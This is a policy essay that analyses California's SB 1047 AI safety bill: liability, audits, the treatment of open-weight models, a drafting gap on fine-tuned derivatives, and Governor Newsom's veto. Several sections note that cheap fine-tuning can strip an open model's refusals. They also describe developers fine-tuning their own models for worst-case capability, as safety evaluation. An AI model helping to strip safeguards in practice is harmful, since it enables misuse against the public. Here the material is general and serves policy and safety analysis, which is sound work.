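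A developer's contracts would not protect it from people who never accepted its terms, such as patients in a hospital that criminals attacked with its AI model. But those patients would still have to show that the developer had a duty to protect them from a stranger's crime, and that the model made a difference. Claims for purely financial losses, which make up much of the damage from a large cyberattack, would be harder still. After a major gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not use negligence law to recover lost income alone.

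Wiener was therefore right that existing law let more people sue, over more models, than SB 1047 would have, though their chances of winning were uncertain. He was wrong to suggest the bill added almost nothing. Tort law does not require a company to hire an auditor or publish a safety protocol, and it normally applies only after someone has been hurt. SB 1047 would also have given the case to a state office with the money and authority to investigate.

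SB 1047 might even have helped private lawsuits. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. An early draft of the bill directed the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capabilities.

### Judging care without agreed tests

On liability, Meta mainly argued that nobody had settled what developers were supposed to do. Rob Sherman criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill required, and that companies and governments were still working out which ones to use. Andreessen Horowitz, SIIA and Lofgren made similar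 arguments.

Sherman was right that the industry had no agreed pass mark. In a 2025 trial, for example, Anthropic found that access to Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but no official standard specified how large an improvement would make releasing the model unreasonable.

But developers were already testing for these dangers. Meta and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, including a promise to test models before release. Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 described tests of whether the model helped people with cyberattacks or with planning chemical and biological attacks. A company that decides its model is safe enough to release must be using some standard, even if others don't share it.

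Courts also judge a company's care without official tests, usually by hearing from experts and looking at what similar companies did. They don't have to accept an industry's habits as good enough. In 1932, a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether a developer ran the tests its rivals ran, what it did about bad results and whether it followed its own protocol, which are all much easier questions to answer than whether a model was safe.

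A developer would still need to know before release whether its precautions were reasonable, and a court would decide that only afterwards. A jury that has just heard about a catastrophe may find the warning signs more obvious than they were. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had worried that the bill used "reasonable" so often that it would be hard to interpret. Guidance from the Government Operations Agency would have helped, but it was not due until January 1, 2027, a year after audits and the largest fines could have begun. Meta's argument therefore supports publishing guidance sooner or delaying the fines more strongly than it supports having no duty of care.

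### Whether a model's benefits would count

The bill did not specify whether a court should weigh a model's benefits when deciding if its risk was unreasonable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* offered little guidance, defining an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable."

Negligence law normally considers how useful an activity is, so a court would probably have let a developer argue that its model was speeding up medical research. The bill's opening findings also mentioned benefits for medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. But none of the four considerations for judging care mentioned benefits, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

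The answer could have decided a case in which a model had a one in 10,000 chance of enabling a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, and the model might save more lives than that by helping researchers find new drugs. Many people would still reject the trade, because those at risk never agreed to it and a pandemic could be much worse than estimated.

Bengio wrote, in discussing open models, that "a democratic process" should decide how to balance risks against benefits. SB 1047 did this only in part. Legislators chose the word "unreasonable," but developers would have applied it first, and if the state sued, a court would have decided later.

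### Self-assessment and audits

This reliance on the developer's judgment fits awkwardly with both Bengio's line about companies grading their own homework and the professors' letter, in which he and his colleagues cited Boeing to show the "horrific" results when regulators allow an industry to regulate itself.

The yearly audits would have been a real check, because an auditor would have had to assess compliance with all of section 22603, including the duty of care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. To do this properly, the auditor would have needed to judge whether the tests and safeguards were good enough, not just confirm that a protocol existed. Its report would have had to list any violations, and the state would have issued binding rules for audits by 2027. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could have been fined.

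The developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, giving the auditor a reason to be lenient. Because audits would have been yearly, a model could have been in use for months before anyone outside the company reviewed the decision to release it. The auditor would have had no power to delay a release. In Bengio's terms, the company would have graded its own homework, though a court might have reviewed its assessment if something went badly wrong.

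That is considerably more than the voluntary promises Bengio was criticizing, but much less than the regulation drug companies face, which he had named as a model. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until a government agency reviews the evidence and approves it. The professors saw the lack of such a requirement as one of the bill's attractions. They could reasonably defend it as a compromise, but it let the company make the first decision about whether to release a model.

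### The case for more liability

Some supporters of AI regulation thought the bill was too lenient. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, supported its safety rules but doubted that following them would make models safe, because nobody yet knew how to do that. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), which the Institute for Law & AI republished that May, he argued that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their frontier models cause.

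Weil thought negligence would be very hard to prove. If every developer uses the same inadequate tests, the state will struggle to show what a more careful company would have done. Under strict liability, a developer pays whether or not anyone can identify its mistake, so it has a reason to look for better precautions than its rivals use. Strict liability would also have answered much of Meta's complaint about missing standards, because a court would not need a standard of care to decide who pays.

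Weil argued that this would fit an existing rule. American courts can apply strict liability to uncommon activities, such as crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal, that create a large, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thought that training a frontier model could qualify. A court might answer that the danger comes mostly from people using the models, which is too common to qualify.

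Even strict liability has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion could spend $20 million to lower the chance of a $50 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so the precaution would save it just $5 million in expected costs, and a company that cared only about its own money would not take it.

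Weil proposed two remedies. The state could require developers of dangerous models to carry insurance, so that an insurer would also have to be convinced the model was safe enough. Courts could also award large punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on the catastrophe that might have happened. SB 1047 never required insurance, and its final text allowed punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which would exclude most accidents. Weil also criticized the bill for basing fines on training cost rather than risk, so that a dangerous model that was cheap to train would bring a smaller fine than a safer, more expensive one.

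His answer to the worry about innovation is less convincing. He argued that if a model does more good than harm, building it should be profitable even for a developer that pays for all the harm, but that holds only if the developer collects enough of the benefit. Vaccines, for example, save many more lives than they take, but lawsuits in the 1980s drove several American manufacturers out of the business, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation program partly to keep the rest. A developer that gives away its model's weights collects even less of the value it creates, so strict liability would burden open models most.

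## Open release of model weights

SB 1047 didn't ban publishing a model's weights. LeCun and Meta thought it would still stop companies from publishing them, because a developer would be responsible for copies it could no longer control. Bengio thought that loss of control was a good reason to have rules before the weights were released.

### Duties before and after release

The bill imposed nearly the same duties on developers whether they sold access to a covered model or gave away its weights, and it had no separate rules for open models. The main exception concerned shutdown.

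The California Legislature limited the required "full shutdown" to the training run and the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, so the developer had no duty to stop a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running on their own machines.

In June 2024 Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to derivatives, a category that included unmodified copies, "controlled by a developer." But another line still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Li wrote in August that the "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Wiener told Lovely that he had never meant it to apply to open models. Brookings thought the June text was unclear enough to explain the confusion. The August amendments added the limit to the other line, making it clear that the shutdown requirement did not ban open models.

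The exception freed open developers from a safety requirement that their closed competitors had to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would be able to switch off a dangerous open model if the world ever needed to. For open models, the bill therefore depended mostly on what developers did before release.

The bill required a developer to explain, before training, how its tests would address "post-training modifications." These included fine-tuning the model, giving it new tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. The developer also had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another dangerous covered model. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards on both the original model and its derivatives.

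These duties would have been harder to meet with open weights. A company that sells access to a model can test it with filters and account checks in place, but a company planning to publish the weights would have had to test the model with the changes a criminal might make. Tracing a derivative model's actions would also have been harder, although the bill required this only "to the extent reasonably possible."

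### Who answered for a modified copy

Brookings noted that under the May 16 version, a company could alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. Under the final bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer.

That much fine-tuning takes 79% of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. At Meta's training speed and the rental prices of early 2024, it would have taken about 21 million chip-hours and cost $59 million. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener had assured developers they were not responsible if someone changed an open model so much that it was effectively a different one. He was right about very large modifications, but very few people who fine-tune models spend close to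 $59 million.

Legislators added the $10 million condition in August to protect small users. Calvin explained that someone who spent less would have no obligations and that no agency could change the figure. Each person's spending counted separately, because someone fine-tuning an open model may not know how much work others have already put into it. If five unconnected groups improved a model one after another and spent $9 million each, none would become its developer, even though together they had spent $45 million.

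The original developer was supposed to remain responsible for such copies. But because of an apparent drafting error, section 22602(f)(3) listed fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The clause also set a maximum of 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Status as worded | Status as supporters described it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | New covered model, fine-tuner responsible | The same |
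| Fewer operations, over $10 million | Derivative, original developer responsible | The same |
| $10 million or less | Neither, unless another part of the list applies | Derivative, original developer responsible |

At the same assumed speed and price, $10 million bought about 5 × 10^24 operations. Read literally, the clause therefore covered only fine-tuning runs that cost between $10 million and $59 million.

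Law firms described the clause differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the wording, including the $10 million condition. Pillsbury left out both thresholds and counted any fine-tuned copy as a derivative. Inside Global Tech read the ceiling on operations as a minimum, which would have made derivatives the same as new covered models. Winston & Strawn's *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024) raised concerns about developers assessing their own costs but did not mention the gap. No published legal comment appears to have called the clause a drafting error.

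The bill's history suggests that it was one. According to Foley, derivatives in July included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and Foley mentioned no minimum cost. When legislators added the $10 million figure in August, they seem to have put the same phrase into both definitions. The phrase protected people who did a little fine-tuning when it was used to define a covered model, but it excluded their copies from the law when it was used to define a derivative.

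The literal reading also makes a model's status as a derivative depend, oddly, on how someone removed its safeguards. A separate part of the list covered modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning," whatever they cost, so the model would be a derivative if someone edited the weights directly, without further training, but not if they used a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning.

A California court might have corrected this. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in a new legal test for insanity, because it did not believe voters had meant to change the old test so drastically. But a developer facing a penalty of tens of millions of dollars would have argued that it was entitled to rely on what the legislature wrote.

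Even on the literal reading, developers would have had to plan tests for cheap fine-tuning, because the definition of post-training modifications had no cost threshold. It would have been less clear whether they had to put safeguards on derivatives or were barred from releasing dangerous ones. The error therefore favored open developers, though the bill's opponents don't seem to have noticed it.

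### LeCun's argument and Meta's objections

LeCun gave the core of his argument in a post that Lovely quoted. Together with his comments on liability, it comes to this:

1. AI startups and academic researchers depend on open models.
2. A developer cannot control what people do with published weights, so it cannot manage its liability for modified copies.
3. Companies will therefore stop publishing the weights of large models.
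4. Without those models, startups will fail and academic research on large models will end.

He did not think his own employer would suffer most. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote.

Meta made a similar case in its June letter to Wiener. According to the Washington Examiner, Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and said the bill would close off an important way for small businesses to compete. In a statement quoted by Reason, a libertarian magazine, Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for misuse. The AI Alliance, a coalition that Meta and IBM had launched, warned that startups would rely more on proprietary systems.

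Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which had less to gain commercially than Meta, wrote to Wiener on August 8. They supported effective AI regulation and welcomed CalCompute, but thought the bill would harm researchers and small businesses. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains open models. The three organizations wanted the law to divide responsibility according to what each party could do to prevent harm. They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. To control how people use an open model, its developer would have to monitor them, which would reduce their privacy.

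They also objected to the phrase "reasonable assurance," to the Frontier Model Division's power over thresholds, and to a definition of open-source models that they considered too narrow. The August amendments addressed the first two complaints, and the final text contained no definition of open-source models. They still worried about modified copies.

A word processor used to write a ransom note is a poor comparison for a model that could cause critical harm. It gives a kidnapper almost nothing that a pencil wouldn't, and under the bill a model had to have materially enabled a catastrophe. Understanding AI made a better comparison to trucks, which people can turn into bombs, and its point was much the same as Ng's about electric motors. But the final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, so the important question is whether the maker of an open model can take any useful precautions.

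### Bengio's argument

Bengio answered the open-source objection in his Fortune article. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but denied that it was "an end in itself." He thought its value depended on what it achieved in each case.

His main concern was that nobody can undo a release. He gave the example of an open model that people were using "at a massive scale" to produce child sexual abuse imagery. The developer's terms of use prohibited this but had no effect once people had the weights. "We can never go back," he wrote. He concluded that society had to act before much more capable models were public. He wanted the public to set the limit through its elected representatives, because otherwise the most reckless or overconfident company would set it for everyone.

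The example shows that a release is irreversible and that terms of use are weak protection. It does less to support SB 1047, because the bill would not have covered the case. Bengio didn't name the model, but Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator of the time, cost about $600,000 to train, according to its developer's chief executive, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Abuse imagery also fell outside the bill's definition of critical harm.

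His point about democracy also has a difficulty. A developer in another country can publish weights that Californians will download, and California's voters have little power over that decision. The bill could cover foreign companies that did business in the state, but a court order can't remove a file that people have already copied around the world.

### How much startups and researchers rely on large open models

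LeCun was right that open weights are valuable to people who can't train their own models. A researcher with the weights can study what happens inside a model, which a company selling access rarely allows. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at Y Combinator in July 2024 that open-weight models help smaller companies bring their ideas to market.

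But the bill would have applied only to the largest of these models, and they are expensive to run. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes in the 16-bit format Meta trained it in, which is more than ten H100 chips can hold. Renting eleven H100s at early 2024 prices would have cost about $31 an hour, or $23,000 a month. A startup with investors could afford that, but many university groups couldn't. Mowshowitz argued that most academic work didn't use frontier models for this reason.

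Small users can still benefit from a large model that they never run. Meta's license let developers use Llama 3.1's outputs to improve other models, so a company could use the large model to train a much smaller one. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models, smaller models might have improved more slowly.

LeCun's claim that there would be no startup ecosystem at all is much harder to defend. Many AI startups were already building on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and paying for each use. Losing the largest open models would have raised startups' costs and given those three companies more power over them. That is a serious harm, but far less than the loss of the whole ecosystem.

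### Liability for copies nobody controls

Researchers have shown that cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so LeCun and Meta were right that a developer can't rely on the refusals it trains into an open model.

If a model without safeguards has a 2% chance of enabling a $500 million attack, the expected harm is $10 million. If a company sells access and its filters and account bans stop nine attempts in ten, the expected harm falls to $1 million. If it publishes the weights and attackers remove the model's refusals, the expected harm stays close to $10 million. The same duty of reasonable care could therefore have allowed the closed release and prohibited the open one.

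The bill's sponsors said little about this difference. Their explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said a developer could open-source any covered model as long as it ran safety tests and reached a reasonable conclusion about the risk. That was correct, but some models would not have passed. Brookings acknowledged that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. Mowshowitz accepted this outcome, arguing that a company that could not publish a model without negligently risking a catastrophe needed to solve that problem first.

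This reply works for a model that tests have shown to be dangerous, but less well when nobody is sure. Understanding AI predicted that company lawyers would be cautious, and that Meta would therefore not publish any model above the threshold. Meta charged most users nothing for Llama and gained only indirectly, for example when outside developers improved its tools, so it had little reason to accept even a small chance of a very large judgment. The prediction was therefore plausible, even though the bill would not have made Meta liable for every misuse.

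### Marginal risk

Whether publishing a model is careless depends on how much danger it adds. In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to work this out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Someone who claims that open models create a danger should go through six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
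3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Give evidence of the additional, or marginal, risk from open models.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

For example, a model may explain how to write a convincing scam email. Criminals already write such emails, and spam filters and banks' fraud checks work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email. The marginal risk, which may be small, is only the extra fraud that gets through because of the model.

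Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They thought the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce and there were few good defenses. Bengio's example was close to the kind of harm where, under this framework, the case against open release was strongest.

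The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). It found too little evidence either to restrict open weights then or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the federal government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. Opponents of SB 1047 could cite the advice against immediate restrictions, but the bill could have supplied some of that evidence by requiring developers of the largest models to test them and keep the results.

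Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each new open model makes an attacker 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did, each developer can say it has added little, but after five releases the attacker is about 3.7 times (1.3^5) as likely to succeed. The bill's public-information exclusion dealt with part of this problem by not counting other covered models as sources, but developers could still have pointed to their rivals' models.

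### Llama 3.1 and a larger successor

Llama 3.1 405B fell well below the bill's threshold, so Meta could have published it without meeting any of these duties. The bill would have covered a successor trained with three times as much compute, which would have used about 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cost about $226 million at early 2024 prices.

Meta would have had to write its protocol and secure the weights before training, even though it planned to release them. This would have made sense because nobody would know whether release was safe until the tests were finished. Meta would then have had to find out what people could do with the model after changing it. The most direct way would have been to fine-tune a copy to be as dangerous as possible and test it.

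If the altered copy gave attackers little more than they could get from a search engine, Meta could have published the weights with good evidence that it had taken care. If the copy could guide a novice through making a virus, publishing would probably have been an unreasonable risk, but Meta could still have sold access with safeguards. The hard cases lie in between, such as a model that saves a trained biologist several weeks of work. In those cases, Meta would have had to make a judgment that a court might later reject, and it could then have faced a first penalty of up to about $23 million, plus any damages.

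Meta's actual plans for a successor did not reach the threshold. In April 2025 it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 288 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 30 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations,

or about half the threshold. Meta published the weights of two smaller Llama 4 models but held Behemoth back.

### Open models after the veto

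Meta became less open even though SB 1047 never became law. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source," citing new safety concerns. In April 2026, the company released its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights.

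Meta, the largest American supporter of open weights, had commercial reasons to publish Llama and could change its mind when those reasons weakened. Its decision to step back undermines any suggestion that companies would have kept publishing their best models if California had left them alone. It also partly tests LeCun's prediction about startups, since startups survived. But other companies remained free to publish, and many did, so a law that discouraged all of them at once might have done more damage.

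By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on November 4. A month later it led the open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1 and presented it as an American alternative. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Epoch AI had estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed models in cyberattack skills by six to seven months.

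With a gap that short, startups could have turned to Chinese models if American companies had stopped publishing large ones, so the collapse LeCun warned of would have been unlikely. But attackers could have used the Chinese models too, which would have reduced the safety benefit Bengio hoped for. The bill might not have covered those models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

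### Can an open developer take reasonable care?

Moonshot took cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that anyone who removed the model's safeguards would get less of it from the model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

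With the precaution, the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But its score still rose 48 points over the previous model's, when it would have risen 57.5 points without the precaution, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a model can still understand how software breaks after its developer removes examples of attacks.

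Knowledge of dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after being fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering caused no noticeable loss of general ability. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Still, a year after EleutherAI signed the letter warning Wiener about modified copies, its researchers had helped find a safeguard that survives a good deal of modification.

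Developers can also test what a model could do if others modified it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added only a little to what other open models could do in biology. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish. The test was close to the one required by SB 1047, a bill OpenAI had opposed and that never became law.

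These cases weaken LeCun's premise that a developer can't manage the risk from modified copies. A developer can choose what the model learns, try to make a dangerous version before anyone else does, and withhold the weights if the results are bad. In that sense, a developer can take reasonable care with open weights, but a model released with some care may still be too dangerous to publish. Under SB 1047, a court considering Kimi K3.1 Pro would have given Moonshot credit for the filtering and then asked whether a model that still scored 81% posed an unreasonable risk.

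Moonshot could have withheld the weights for longer while software maintainers used the model to find and fix flaws in their code. But maintainers already had a large backlog of flaws found by AI, so a delay of a few months would have helped only if they could fix them much faster.

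## Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, a day before his deadline. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it. He did not give harm to open models as a reason, though LeCun and Meta had warned about it most loudly. He agreed with the bill's supporters on points that many opponents disputed.

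| Opponents' argument | Newsom's written position |
|---|---|
| Size is the wrong basis for regulation | Agreed |
| The bill lacks a scientific basis | Agreed |
| The bill could hold back innovation | Agreed, briefly |
| The catastrophes are hypothetical | Disagreed that there was no problem to solve |
| Congress should handle the subject | Disagreed |
| Companies will stop publishing weights | Not mentioned |
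| Developers will pay for other people's misuse | Not mentioned |

### The written objections

Newsom wrote that the central question in the debate was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by "the system's actual risks." Ng and LeCun had long argued against regulating the underlying technology. In August, the technology trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups had also told Newsom that the bill's fundamental problem was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

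Newsom then warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He gave no example. The closest source for this argument is the Assembly privacy committee, which had noted in June that the threshold could miss dangerous models. Industry groups had little reason to ask for rules on smaller models. Two members of Congress did want legislators to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements as large ones, and said so in a letter to the Assembly's speaker that they copied to Newsom (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). But they worried that a few regulated companies would gain influence over their regulator, not that small models were dangerous.

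Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is again the view that laws should target applications. The law firm Covington & Burling compared this view to Colorado's 2024 AI law, which focuses on systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them.

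His last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. "Empirical trajectory analysis" is not a standard term, but the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published the same day, used similar words to describe a study of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. Lofgren and Eshoo had complained in August of "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

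An even closer source appeared five days before the veto. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. They saw no solid evidence for the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act or in Biden's executive order, which used the same figure as SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li was one of the 17 authors, and on the day of the veto Newsom named her as one of three experts who would help the state develop safeguards. The other two, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined her and most of her co-authors on a follow-up article, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025). The 2024 paper therefore probably influenced the veto message, though there is no direct evidence that Newsom used it.

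### Where Newsom agreed with Bengio's side

Newsom wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, which was close to Bengio's argument for acting early. He added that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state should put proactive guardrails in place. He also disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, a position NetChoice and its allies had come close to by calling the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical."

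Newsom also thought California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Lofgren and Eshoo had argued instead that the state should defer to the federal government on AI. Newsom wanted "severe consequences for bad actors," but did not specify whether he meant people who misuse models, careless developers or both.

These concessions make the veto harder to explain, because SB 1047 centered on a written safety protocol. Newsom did not object to the protocol, the audits, the incident reports or the whistleblower protections. Even Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed the bill, liked its whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements.

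None of the alternatives Newsom listed required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks and health insurance decisions. One of them, SB 896, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. He also pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing.

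### What he said in public before the veto

On September 17, Newsom discussed the bill on stage at Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he worried that it would discourage AI development and said of California's lead, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He was still weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He said some of the other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical."

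Covington & Burling quote a part of Newsom's remarks that Bloomberg left out, in which he worried about the chilling effect "particularly in the open source community." Opponents were then collecting signatures for an *Open Letter* to him, which warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect." "Chilling effect" is too common a phrase to prove that he took it from them, but he had clearly heard the argument and thought it worth repeating.

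Newsom's veto message left out the concern about open models that he had raised twelve days earlier. Amendments can't explain the omission, because the legislature had finished with the bill in August. He may have learned more about how the bill treated open models, or decided that the concern was weaker than he first thought. It would also have been hard to reconcile with his complaint in the message that the bill didn't cover smaller models. Almost every open model at the time was below the bill's compute threshold, so a law that covered smaller models would have applied to many more open ones.

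It is equally notable that Newsom did not raise liability, although Li and LeCun had objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for crimes they did not commit. His spoken and written reasons overlap mainly on innovation and California's lead in the industry. He opened the veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but mentioned the possible harm to innovation only in passing.

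### Whether the objections fit together

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are consistent if Newsom meant that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. A size threshold could miss a small model that helps run an electrical grid and catch a large one that answers customers' questions about late parcels.

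Newsom's objections are less convincing as reasons for a veto. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate some small models too. California could have begun with the largest models and added others later. Leaving all of them without the bill's safeguards makes sense only if a partial law would be worse than none.

The "false sense of security" Newsom warned of could justify the veto, since people who think a problem is solved may stop working on it. But the effect would have to be large. If the biggest models account for 60% of the risk and the law would cut that risk by a third, total risk would fall by 20%. To cancel that gain, complacency would have to increase the risk from all other models by half. Newsom offered no evidence of an effect that size, and he could have reduced it by telling the public what the law did not cover.

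Newsom's point about deployment has a different problem. SB 1047 put its duties on the developer of a model, and a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions would usually have had none. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his commentary on the veto that the bill did not restrict functions at all. This is slightly too strong, because a ban on releasing a dangerous model would also have stopped people from using it for harmless tasks. But a model that has harmless uses can still be dangerous. The same model that answers questions about parcels could help someone else plan a cyberattack, and that person would not register the use as high-risk.

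Regulating by deployment would therefore work better for protecting the electrical grid than for preventing the weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 targeted. It could also be burdensome. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and welcomed the veto, said California already made companies seeking state contracts document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that such rules would spread through the economy.

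A better argument for the veto would have been that the bill's harms outweighed its benefits. The bill would help less if it missed many dangerous models, and do more harm if it drove companies away or discouraged research. Newsom hinted at this comparison but did not estimate the benefits or the harms.

### The demand for evidence

Newsom could refuse to wait for a catastrophe and still ask for evidence without contradicting himself, because testing models' capabilities can provide it. But developers hold much of this evidence, and SB 1047 would have made them collect more.

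Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell developed this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and cited Newsom's message as an example of the reasoning they opposed. They argued that if governments demand strong evidence before requiring transparency, they will find that evidence harder to get. They also thought a good record could mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights helped engineers disregard warnings before it exploded in 1986. They noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more research to delay regulation.

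Casper and colleagues criticized the September paper for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to industry. Li had co-founded the startup World Labs, and Joelle Pineau, listed only as a McGill University professor, was also vice president of AI research at Meta. The paper should have disclosed these ties, but they do not show that its argument was wrong.

Bommasani and colleagues called for testing before release, incident reports and more transparency from developers, all of which SB 1047 would have provided. They also thought that much riskier models were likely "in the near future." Their demand for strong evidence applied to "highly committal policy," a description that fits the bill's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk better than its testing and reporting duties. The controlled trials available in 2024 had found that models gave little help in planning biological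 attacks. Newsom therefore had some grounds for doubting that strict limits on release were needed yet, but the lack of evidence was also a reason to require developers to look for it.

### Letters, lobbying and polls

Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill if it reached him. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that they acknowledged it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy." Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again four days later, after the Assembly committee had amended the bill. They acknowledged improvements but still opposed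 it, and suggested controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons.

Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported speculation that she wanted to weaken Wiener, who might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this motive on KQED, saying her position had "nothing to do with elections." Newsom also called the bill "well-intentioned," though politicians often use this phrase for bills they are about to reject.

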